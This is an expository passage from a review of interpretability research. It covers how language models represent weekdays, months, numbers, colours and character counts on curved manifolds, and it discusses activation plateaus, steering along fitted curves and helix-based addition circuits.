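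## Does the space between named values mean anything?

For temperature, researchers observe only some points on the manifold and interpolate the rest, so the space between the observed points may not mean anything to the model. Weekdays are an extreme case because a language model has tokens for Monday and Tuesday but none for a point a third of the way between them. Researchers therefore average the activations for each day and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages. They can fit this curve even if the model never uses the points between the days.

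The space between named values matters for steering, which often sends activations through it. It also matters for deciding whether the weekdays are one feature or seven, since Olah proposed continuity as a test. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) define the "continuous manifold assumption" as the idea that every point on a fitted manifold corresponds to a value of the concept. In their view, supporting it requires evidence that activations between the named values occur on ordinary inputs and that they affect later computation as an intermediate value would.

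### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues looked for the first kind of evidence in Mistral 7B. They gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekday names. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

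We would expect this if the circle represented time continuously. But Engels and colleagues presented the result as a plot and did not compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time.

They also set layer 5 activations to many points inside and outside the circle, and recorded which day the model gave in answer to a calendar question. The answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This result fits a continuous circle and seven separate rays equally well, because the researchers recorded only the highest-scoring day.

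### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues made the most detailed case for continuity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day is four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, with one extra category for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two lists of probabilities p and q by

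d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²)

The Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The outputs for weekdays also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the leftover probability to the days next to its answer.

To test whether the activation curve controls the output curve, the researchers moved activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. They then started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The activation paths they found followed the activation curve better than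 a straight line did.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total departure from the output curve, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total departure from the output curve, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
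| Match to the activation curve (R²), path found by search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Match to the activation curve (R²), straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The method also worked on arrangements that the model could only have learned from the prompt. In one test, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk on the grid. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one axis of that surface changed the model's position in one direction of the grid and barely affected its position in the other.

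These results show that a straight line is a poor route between distant values, but they show much less about what happens between neighbouring ones. The correlations compare distances between named values, so they would be equally high whether the output changed gradually between two days or stayed still and then jumped. The output curve is also an interpolation. Goodfire's *Manifold steering* describes it as a path fitted through seven clusters of outputs that form a rough circle.

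Even if a model's output changes gradually from Tuesday to Wednesday, the points in between may not represent times between the two days. Halfway along, the model gives the two days similar probabilities, which could equally reflect uncertainty about which day is correct. Softmax also turns gradual changes in the tokens' scores into gradual changes in probability, so some smoothness near the output is automatic.

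### Activation plateaus

When researchers interpolate between activations in early layers, the output often stays almost the same and then changes abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, giving vectors A and B. They replaced A with points along the straight line to B, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation moved.

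For prompts that differed only in whether they ended with "was very" or "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The flat parts are called activation plateaus. For prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of a small model changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights had almost none. Several other model families showed similar results, but Google's Gemma did not.

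Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect to the MLPs in GPT-2 Large. When they held the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter and the jumps sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement.

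They measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives:

J_ij = ∂y_i / ∂x_j

Here x is the input vector and y is the output vector. The length of Jv measures the response to a small step in direction v. The Frobenius norm, √(Σ J_ij²), combines the responses in all directions. This norm was low on the plateaus and high at the jumps. Since real activations tend to be on plateaus, low sensitivity might mark the parts of activation space that a model uses.

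### Seven dips in sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues applied this idea to the weekday circle. They used 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and fitted a spline through the seven average activations at the weekday token, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. To steer a sentence about day s, they replaced its activation a with

h′ = a + σ(u) − c_s

where c_s is the average for day s and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. They made this change at layer 2 and measured the response at the end of the sentence in layer 28. They avoided calendar questions in the main experiment because such questions push the model towards naming one of seven days. The day names had a total probability of 74% after the calendar questions and only 2% after the new sentences.

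As the activation moved around the curve in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The pattern became more pronounced with every few layers. The Jacobian's Frobenius norm had seven minima over the surrounding plane, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel, which is where the paper gets its title.

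The size of the effect depended strongly on the direction of the small change and on the model. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
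| Random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row is good evidence that early steering along the ring has step-like effects, at least in the two larger models. The last row is weaker evidence that points on the ring between days are unnatural activations. That claim depends on overall sensitivity, which differs by only 12% in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL.

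The steps might have come from the vocabulary, which contains seven day names and nothing between them. To check, the researchers excluded all the day names from the output and measured the response again. It was much smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The day names therefore explain only part of the effect.

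### Looking for something between the days

If the space between days has a meaning, some input should produce an activation there. The experiment by Engels and colleagues makes time of day the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave a clock time and a day, and found that activations varied with the time in a direction almost perpendicular to their variation with the day. 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the weekday plane.

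The small remainder shifted the days in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but by 6.3 degrees at most. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if noon were at each day's average position and midnight halfway to the next day, 11 p.m. should be 20 to 27 degrees from the average. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts about as large as times of day did.

A small shift could still matter if it affected the model's predictions. The researchers took sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moved the weekday's activation along the ring, and calculated the model's average predicted hour. If the ring represents continuous time, moving halfway to the next day should change the prediction by 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early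 times, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model thus represents the time of day that affects its predictions outside the ring.

Positions between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and read the activation at the final full stop. The activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the direction of one of the two named days. If the model had averaged the two days' vectors, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would have pointed towards Tuesday. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius as the sentence became less certain, while the distance from the nearest day's direction hardly changed.

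This resembles Olah's idea that a vector's length gives a feature's intensity, with each day as a separate ray. It also shows how averages can mislead, since the activations for an evenly balanced sentence formed two groups and their average would have fallen in the gap between them. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. But for neighbouring days the two groups were too close to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative about the short stretches a continuous ring would need to fill.

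Finally, the researchers tested ordinary text, using 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and the rest for the test. At first the activations seemed to fill the space between days. The typical scatter around a day's average was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart.

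Most of this scatter came from the context. The researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the context gives to all the days equally, but not a rotation around the ring, which moves each day in a different direction. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters.

This is good evidence that context rarely moves a named day around the ring, but the sample includes only tokens that name a day. In a transformer, their activations depend only on the words up to that point, so the activation at "Monday" is the same whether or not "night" follows. Related words may be more likely to fall between days, as "weekend" did in Mistral.

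### Why early and late steering differ

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth results of Wurgaft and colleagues to steering at a late layer. A change at layer 28 passes through only about four more layers, so few MLPs remain to flatten some differences and exaggerate others. Roughly, if the 26 layers from layer 2 to layer 28 contributed equally to Llama's 3.71-fold contrast along the ring, each would increase it by about 5%, and four layers would produce only a 1.22-fold contrast.

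The two experiments also steered different representations. In a calendar question, the early layers represent the day named in the question at that day's token, while the late layers represent the answer at the end of the prompt. Steering the weekday token produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering the end of the prompt never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. Wurgaft and colleagues were therefore steering an answer the model had almost finished computing. When Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but steered the weekday token at layer 2, the steps returned, with a contrast of 3.56 along the ring.

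Low sensitivity is hard to interpret because nobody fully understands what causes plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested one explanation in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. A model that computes with features in superposition has to suppress interference while keeping real signals, so it should respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two features' directions.

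They rotated early activations towards various directions and recorded the angle at which the output left its plateau. If each of two directions needs an angle α₁, their model predicts that an equal mixture needs an angle α with

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁

When p is 2, the mixture needs the same angle as either direction alone. For directions between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3 across six language models, so the sine of the mixture's angle had to be about 5% larger than for either direction alone. For random directions, p was close to 2.

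This connects plateaus to features, but the effect is small, and the experiment compared separate concepts such as wealth and gender, not points on one curve. Plateaus might also form around common inputs. "Tuesday" appears in a huge number of sentences, and a model has to treat small variations in the word's activation alike. If plateaus form this way, even a continuous quantity like temperature could have dips in sensitivity at its most common values, such as round numbers.

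The result may also depend on the choice of spline. A different curve through the same seven averages might pass through less sensitive regions, although the map of the surrounding plane makes this less likely within that plane. The most important limit is that Gupta and colleagues studied only one concept, whose values are discrete in ordinary language. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

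### Colour, number and position

For a continuous concept, the same tests should give different results. Inputs with intermediate values should produce activations between those for the named values, and early steering should lead to intermediate behaviour. Sensitivity should not dip at every named value unless those values are especially common. If colour were like the weekdays, steering from green to blue would keep the model's behaviour close to "green" for most of the way and then switch it to "blue", without any intermediate behaviour corresponding to turquoise.

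Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this test in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They showed 100 evenly spaced hues to three models that process both images and text, and averaged the image activations for each hue. The hues formed a closed curve without obvious gaps, but those that people call "green" were bunched together. The researchers leave open whether the bunching comes from the language model's vocabulary or from the image representation.

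An image network is a continuous function of the pixel values, so a small change in hue will usually cause a small change in activation, which makes the unbroken curve less surprising. The spacing of the hues is more informative, and it was related to the models' behaviour. When the models had to choose which of several coloured squares best matched a target, similarity between the hue vectors predicted their confidence with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. The positions of hues between the basic colours therefore carry information about what the models do, although this evidence is correlational.

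A model trained only on text would be a harder test, because it receives colours as words. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared activations for colour descriptions with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The match was weak, scoring between 0 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It peaked in the early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. A colour version of the weekday experiment should therefore use those earlier layers, and a failure near the output would not rule out a continuous representation of colour in the model.

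For number, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, found that language models can respond sensibly to inputs that never occur in text. They asked Llama 3 how many fruits a sentence mentioned when it repeated the word "apple" four times, and then reduced what they call the duration of each "apple" token. In their method, the weight that attention gives to token k is proportional to

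D_k exp(q·k_k / √d)

where D_k is the duration, q and k_k are the query and key vectors, and d is their dimension. An ordinary token has a duration of 1, and halving the duration halves this term. As the researchers reduced it, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, with gradual changes in probability between them. In 200 similar tasks, the models gave far more distinct answers than one would expect if they counted only whole tokens.

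Marro and colleagues also found that models interpret an input vector between two tokens' vectors as something distinct from either token, so an unfamiliar activation can still be meaningful. But these experiments satisfy only the second of Gupta and colleagues' requirements, because half-length tokens do not occur naturally. The experiments also do not test positions along a number manifold. The curves that Sarfati and colleagues found for the mean of a list of numbers come closer to meeting the requirements, because a mean can take any value and curved steering produced intermediate means.

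*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined how three models represent the size of numbers, position in a table, indentation and bracket depth. One-dimensional curves emerged when the model could get the value from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. These results suggest that clean curves may be most common where continuity is hardest to test. If each token names a value, the points on the curve between tokens may be as meaningless as those between weekdays.

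The clearest evidence that intermediate values are meaningful comes from position. Wurgaft and colleagues studied a car in a simulated valley, where it can be anywhere along a continuous range, and fitted their curve to activations from 100 simulated runs. Under curved steering, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly along the hill, through positions that also occur in ordinary runs. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and along an output curve. The correlation is less convincing than the images, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from how close each activation was to the average for each position. The network was also small and trained only on this simulation. For language models, position in a line of text is a promising equivalent, because every character count in the range that Gurnee and colleagues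 studied can occur in ordinary text, so much less of the curve has to be interpolated.

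## Does the model compute with the shape?

A model might not compute with a shape even if every point on it has a meaning. If moving an activation to a different point changes the answer to match, the model uses the information stored there. It is harder to show that the model uses the geometry (the order, distances and angles of the points), because the answer would often change in the same way if each value had its own unrelated direction.

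### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday and month circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They combined each of the seven days with offsets of one to seven days (49 prompts) and each of the 12 months with offsets of one to 12 months (144 prompts). Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic on it.

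The researchers reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them onto a circle of radius 1. They then replaced the whole activation with

h′ = h̄ + Q(p_new − p̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all prompts, p̄ is the probe's reading of that average, and p_new is the new day's point on the ideal circle. The matrix Q converts the two coordinates back into an activation vector. The rest of the activation is set to its average, so later layers can get the day from this token only through the position on the circle.

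In each prompt, they tried all the other days or months and measured how far the new correct answer's score rose above the old one's. In early layers, the effect was almost as large as that of replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, which is surprising because those components contain the circle. This is probably because the five-component test left the rest of the activation unchanged, and traces of the original day there could still affect later layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the circle is the better description.

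A more useful check was to intervene in the weekday plane that the researchers had found by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, this left the new answer 2.01 points ahead on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they applied both at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect. The circle is therefore unlikely to be an accident of fitting a probe to 49 prompts.

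These experiments show that a position on the circle is enough for the rest of the model to identify the day in the question, but not how the model adds two days to it. A later layer could recognize each of the seven points with its own linear probe and look up its number, such as 1 for Monday. The same lookup would work if the days were seven perpendicular directions, and swapping those directions would change the answer in the same way. A model that calculated with the circle would instead rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a full turn to reach Wednesday.

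### Adding months like ordinary numbers

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B does not add months by rotating around the calendar circle. To find the month six months after August by rotation, one would start at August's angle of 240 degrees and turn 180 degrees to reach 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, or February. Another method is to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answer, but only the second produces 14 as an intermediate step, because 14 and 2 are the same point on a circle of months.

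The researchers first looked for where the addition happens. They used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace whose contents they could swap between two prompts with a predictable effect on the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, swapping either the named month or the offset worked more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, the success rate for swapping the named month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked every time. Ordinary sums such as "6+8=" followed a similar pattern at the same layer.

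A circle was visible at the named month's own token throughout the network. But at the last token, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers searched only the first five principal components and could have missed a circle with less variance.

Patching between the two kinds of problem gave stronger evidence. Moving the contents of the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". These patches worked for months about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own, and for weekdays and hours at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, moving the contents from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made Llama answer 14.

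Month questions whose sums are 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but when patched into an addition prompt, they produced 9 and 21. A circle of 12 months could not have distinguished these two sums. For questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the patches still produced the correct sum (30 in this example). Llama had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

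A learned subspace can produce false matches, as the invented rule about "man" and "woman" showed. A false match is less likely here because the researchers trained the subspaces on each task separately, and the predictions for moving activations between tasks could easily have failed.

The results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. Moving a day around the circle at the day's own token in an early layer changes an input to the addition, whatever method the model uses to add. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer's circle, which appears only after the addition.

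Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may use its circle differently. They tested only forward steps, not questions such as "what month is four months before July?" They also did not work out how Llama converts 14 into February, and the calendar circle might still play a part in that conversion.

### Numbers as a helix

The addition that replaces the calendar circle seems to use its own circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that GPT-J's activations vary across the numbers in strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The first principal component also increased roughly linearly from 0 to 99.

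A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix. They modelled the activation for the number a as

h_a = C B(a), with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, one for the straight part and two for each period T, and the matrix C places them in activation space. They added the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The shape is a generalized helix because it has four periods, where an ordinary helix has one.

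To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. Nanda and colleagues had proposed this method for one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, and researchers now call it the Clock algorithm. For 6 + 8, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum, less any full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | Remainder of 4 after division by 5 |
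| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | Last digit is 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The largest circle could give the answer alone, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. On the circle with period 2, they are at opposite points.

A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so adding angles takes multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

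This is harder than adding two vectors, and no linear map can do it. If a model works this way, it uses the geometry of the circles as well as the information on them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix point for the right number, and measured how much this raised the right answer's score. For comparison, they patched in the whole activation from the correct prompt, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives each method's effect in GPT-J at its best layer, as a share of the whole activation's effect.

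| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% | 44% |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition and subtraction, even though the helix was computed from the number alone and the principal components came from the real activation. The helix also did much better than a polynomial curve with the same number of terms, so the result depends on the kind of curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. On the last three tasks, the principal components did better, which suggests that the activations contain structure the helix misses.

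The researchers then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with waves fitted to a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

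However, they could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into one. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities like the one above, but small transformers can also add angles by a different method called the Pizza algorithm. There is therefore strong evidence for the Clock's inputs and outputs, but only weak evidence for the calculation between them. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

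*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar difference between the models. Removing the subspace of a fitted shape at a middle layer lowered addition accuracy by 39 percentage points in GPT-J, 16 in Pythia and 13 in Llama. In all three models, the drop was smaller at the other layers tested. Removing a subspace deletes the information in it however that information is arranged, so this result shows where the calculation happens but not that it depends on a particular shape.

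### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama partly fill this gap. In the MLP of layer 18, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that write mainly into the subspace holding the sum. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

As the sum increases, the activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls in a regular cycle. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, and the total for a group points towards the right position on the circle. This is similar to how the activations of the ten idealized curve neurons together gave an angle.

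The formula for adding angles multiplies a quantity from one angle by a quantity from the other. Llama's design helps with this because each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one through a function similar to ReLU. On calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one weighted sum for the day, month or hour and the other for the offset. The remaining neurons mix the two in each weighted sum, as do all 28 on ordinary addition problems.

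The groups also have the effects you would expect from their periods. The group with period 2 consists of two neurons. When the researchers switched off just these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

The researchers also tried to control the sum directly. They trained probes for the circles only on ordinary addition, then used them to set the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Llama's answers changed to match the new sum. If the question asks which month is four months after March, for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

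Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of this work, treats the steering result as proof that the network computes with these circles. A footnote calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because the researchers had enlarged the circles to many times their natural size. The scaling factor was 10. Feucht and colleagues take this enlargement to mean that the circles alone may not fully override the model's later computation. Another possible reason for it is that they steered along the probes' directions, and the best direction for reading a feature is often not the best one for changing it.

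An unexpected error, which occurred without any enlargement, supports the idea that the model computes with the circles. When the researchers patched "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The hundreds digit has to come from something else, and a question about months never needs a hundreds digit.

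Llama seems to answer calendar questions by computing with the circles of base-10 arithmetic, not the circle of the calendar. Goodfire suggests that this is efficient because a network with limited parameters can reuse one addition mechanism for several tasks. This finding also means that a researcher who finds a shape matching a task can't assume that the model uses that shape to solve it.

### Rotating a curve to find the end of a line

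The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues includes evidence about the weights that compare positions on two curves. Many emails, court rulings and scanned articles have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to count the characters in the line so far, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

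Claude stores the character count on the twisting curve described earlier, which lies mostly in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why it bends, one of which is resolution. If the counts lay along a single ray from the origin, neighbouring counts would be very close together unless the vector for 150 were enormous. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length.

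This compromise also produces ripples in the similarity between points. The researchers took points around a circle, each similar only to its close neighbours, and compressed them from 150 dimensions into five. After compression, the similarity between two points fell below zero as the distance between them grew, then rose again. Claude's vectors for character counts have the same pattern.

The other reason is that a curve makes comparison easy. An attention head compares two tokens by taking a dot product. If the current count i and the line width k were simply lengths along one direction, their dot product would be i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. Now suppose that both are on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk, where ω is the angle per character. If the head first rotates the counts by ωε, the dot product becomes

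cos(ω(i − k + ε))

This is highest when i = k − ε, so a peak means that ε characters remain, whatever the line width. The real curves use more dimensions than a circle, which allows a sharper peak.

The researchers found this rotation in the model's weights. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths were only weakly aligned, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After the head's weights transformed them, each width was almost perfectly aligned with a count slightly below it. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

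This result depends on the shape in a way the weekday interventions did not. If each of the 150 counts and 150 widths had its own perpendicular direction, a linear map could match each pair separately. But a linear map between two six-dimensional spaces has only 36 adjustable numbers, so it can align more than 100 pairs at a constant offset only if the two curves have nearly the same shape.

One head's output is almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and together they distinguish all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real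 text, where it scored 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

They also intervened on the curve. Removing its six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In a more precise test, they took a line that had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. A similar change to the represented number of characters remaining had the same effect.

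Another test needed no artificial activations. Some of the counting heads find the start of a line by attending to the previous line break, but in lists of code changes they attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Claude no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones were mainly related to code, and strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the account of how Claude counts, but it tests where the heads attend, not the rotation of the curve.

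The mechanism also appears outside Claude. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar helix for character counts in Llama 3.1 8B. Three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance in the average activations. Removing those three dimensions greatly increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

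### The same calculation in discrete features

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the mechanism without a curve, using the ten dictionary features mentioned earlier. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position. In this description, the attention head connects many separate pairs of features. For example, it responds when a feature for "35 to 50 characters so far" and one for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" are both active. The researchers regard the two descriptions as equivalent, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction error.

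The interventions can't settle whether the basic unit is a curve or a direction, because moving along the curve also changes which features are active. The argument for the curve is simplicity, since one rotation replaces a large table of connections. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of the discrete description a "complexity tax". But they needed the discrete features to find the curve. Their first attempts with probes and patching failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For instance, they had not thought to separate the character count from the line width.

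The way Claude builds the curve also fits the idea that features add. In the first layer, the output of each important attention head lies along an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. Five heads from this layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Later heads rotate the curve as a whole.

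### Training a model towards a shape

If a shape is useful for a calculation, giving it to a model during training should help. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* by adding a term to the training loss that pulls each item's representation towards its own point on a chosen manifold. The manifold for numbers was a helix. In a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training data, the added term raised accuracy on new addition problems from 18% to 70%.

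Both figures are averages over all of training, so they reflect how quickly a model learns as well as how accurate it ends up. The helix improved accuracy at every size up to 1.07 billion parameters. Zhao also fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo-2-7B that was still learning to add. With the helix, it reached 90% accuracy about five times faster than without it, and finished at 100% rather than about 95%.

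The improvement shows that a network can benefit from a helix, but not that ordinary models use one. The extra loss gives the network information about which tokens are numbers and how they are ordered, which it would otherwise have to learn from text. This could speed up learning even if the network added numbers by some other method. When Zhao trained a model on six shapes at once, the targets for five of them encoded the answers, which could account for part of that improvement. A model without the helix might also learn a different method that works just as well once it has enough data.

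Todd and colleagues tested more directly whether the shape caused this kind of improvement. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about months up to 95 months ahead, and it answered 36.3% of the 1,074 questions correctly. They then trained a small set of extra weights on questions where the starting month's number plus the offset was at most 24. The training only moved the activations for the starting month and the offset towards ideal base-10 circles at layer 18, without using the answers. Accuracy on all the questions rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% they got by training on the answers.

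This is weaker evidence that Llama computes with those circles than it seems, because training towards them also changed something else, which produced most of the improvement. When the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose by just one point, to 37.3%. Most of the improvement returned when they copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most.

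Line breaking gave a similar result. The original Llama missed the correct position by an average of 13.5 characters. Training it towards an ideal helix reduced the error to 7.3, while training it on the line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Copying just the improved helix into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9. Removing the three dimensions of the original helix had caused large errors, so Llama needs the information in them. But a neater helix alone barely improves its predictions.

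## How common are curved features, and what do linear tools miss?

Weekdays, months, numbers and character counts are well-studied examples of curved features, but a few examples can't show how common such features are. Researchers can keep using linear probes and steering vectors if curved features are rare enough to treat as exceptions, but these tools may often fail if such features are common. Nobody has a reliable estimate yet of what percentage of features are curved, and the attempts to find one disagree.

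### Two circles in about 2,000 clusters

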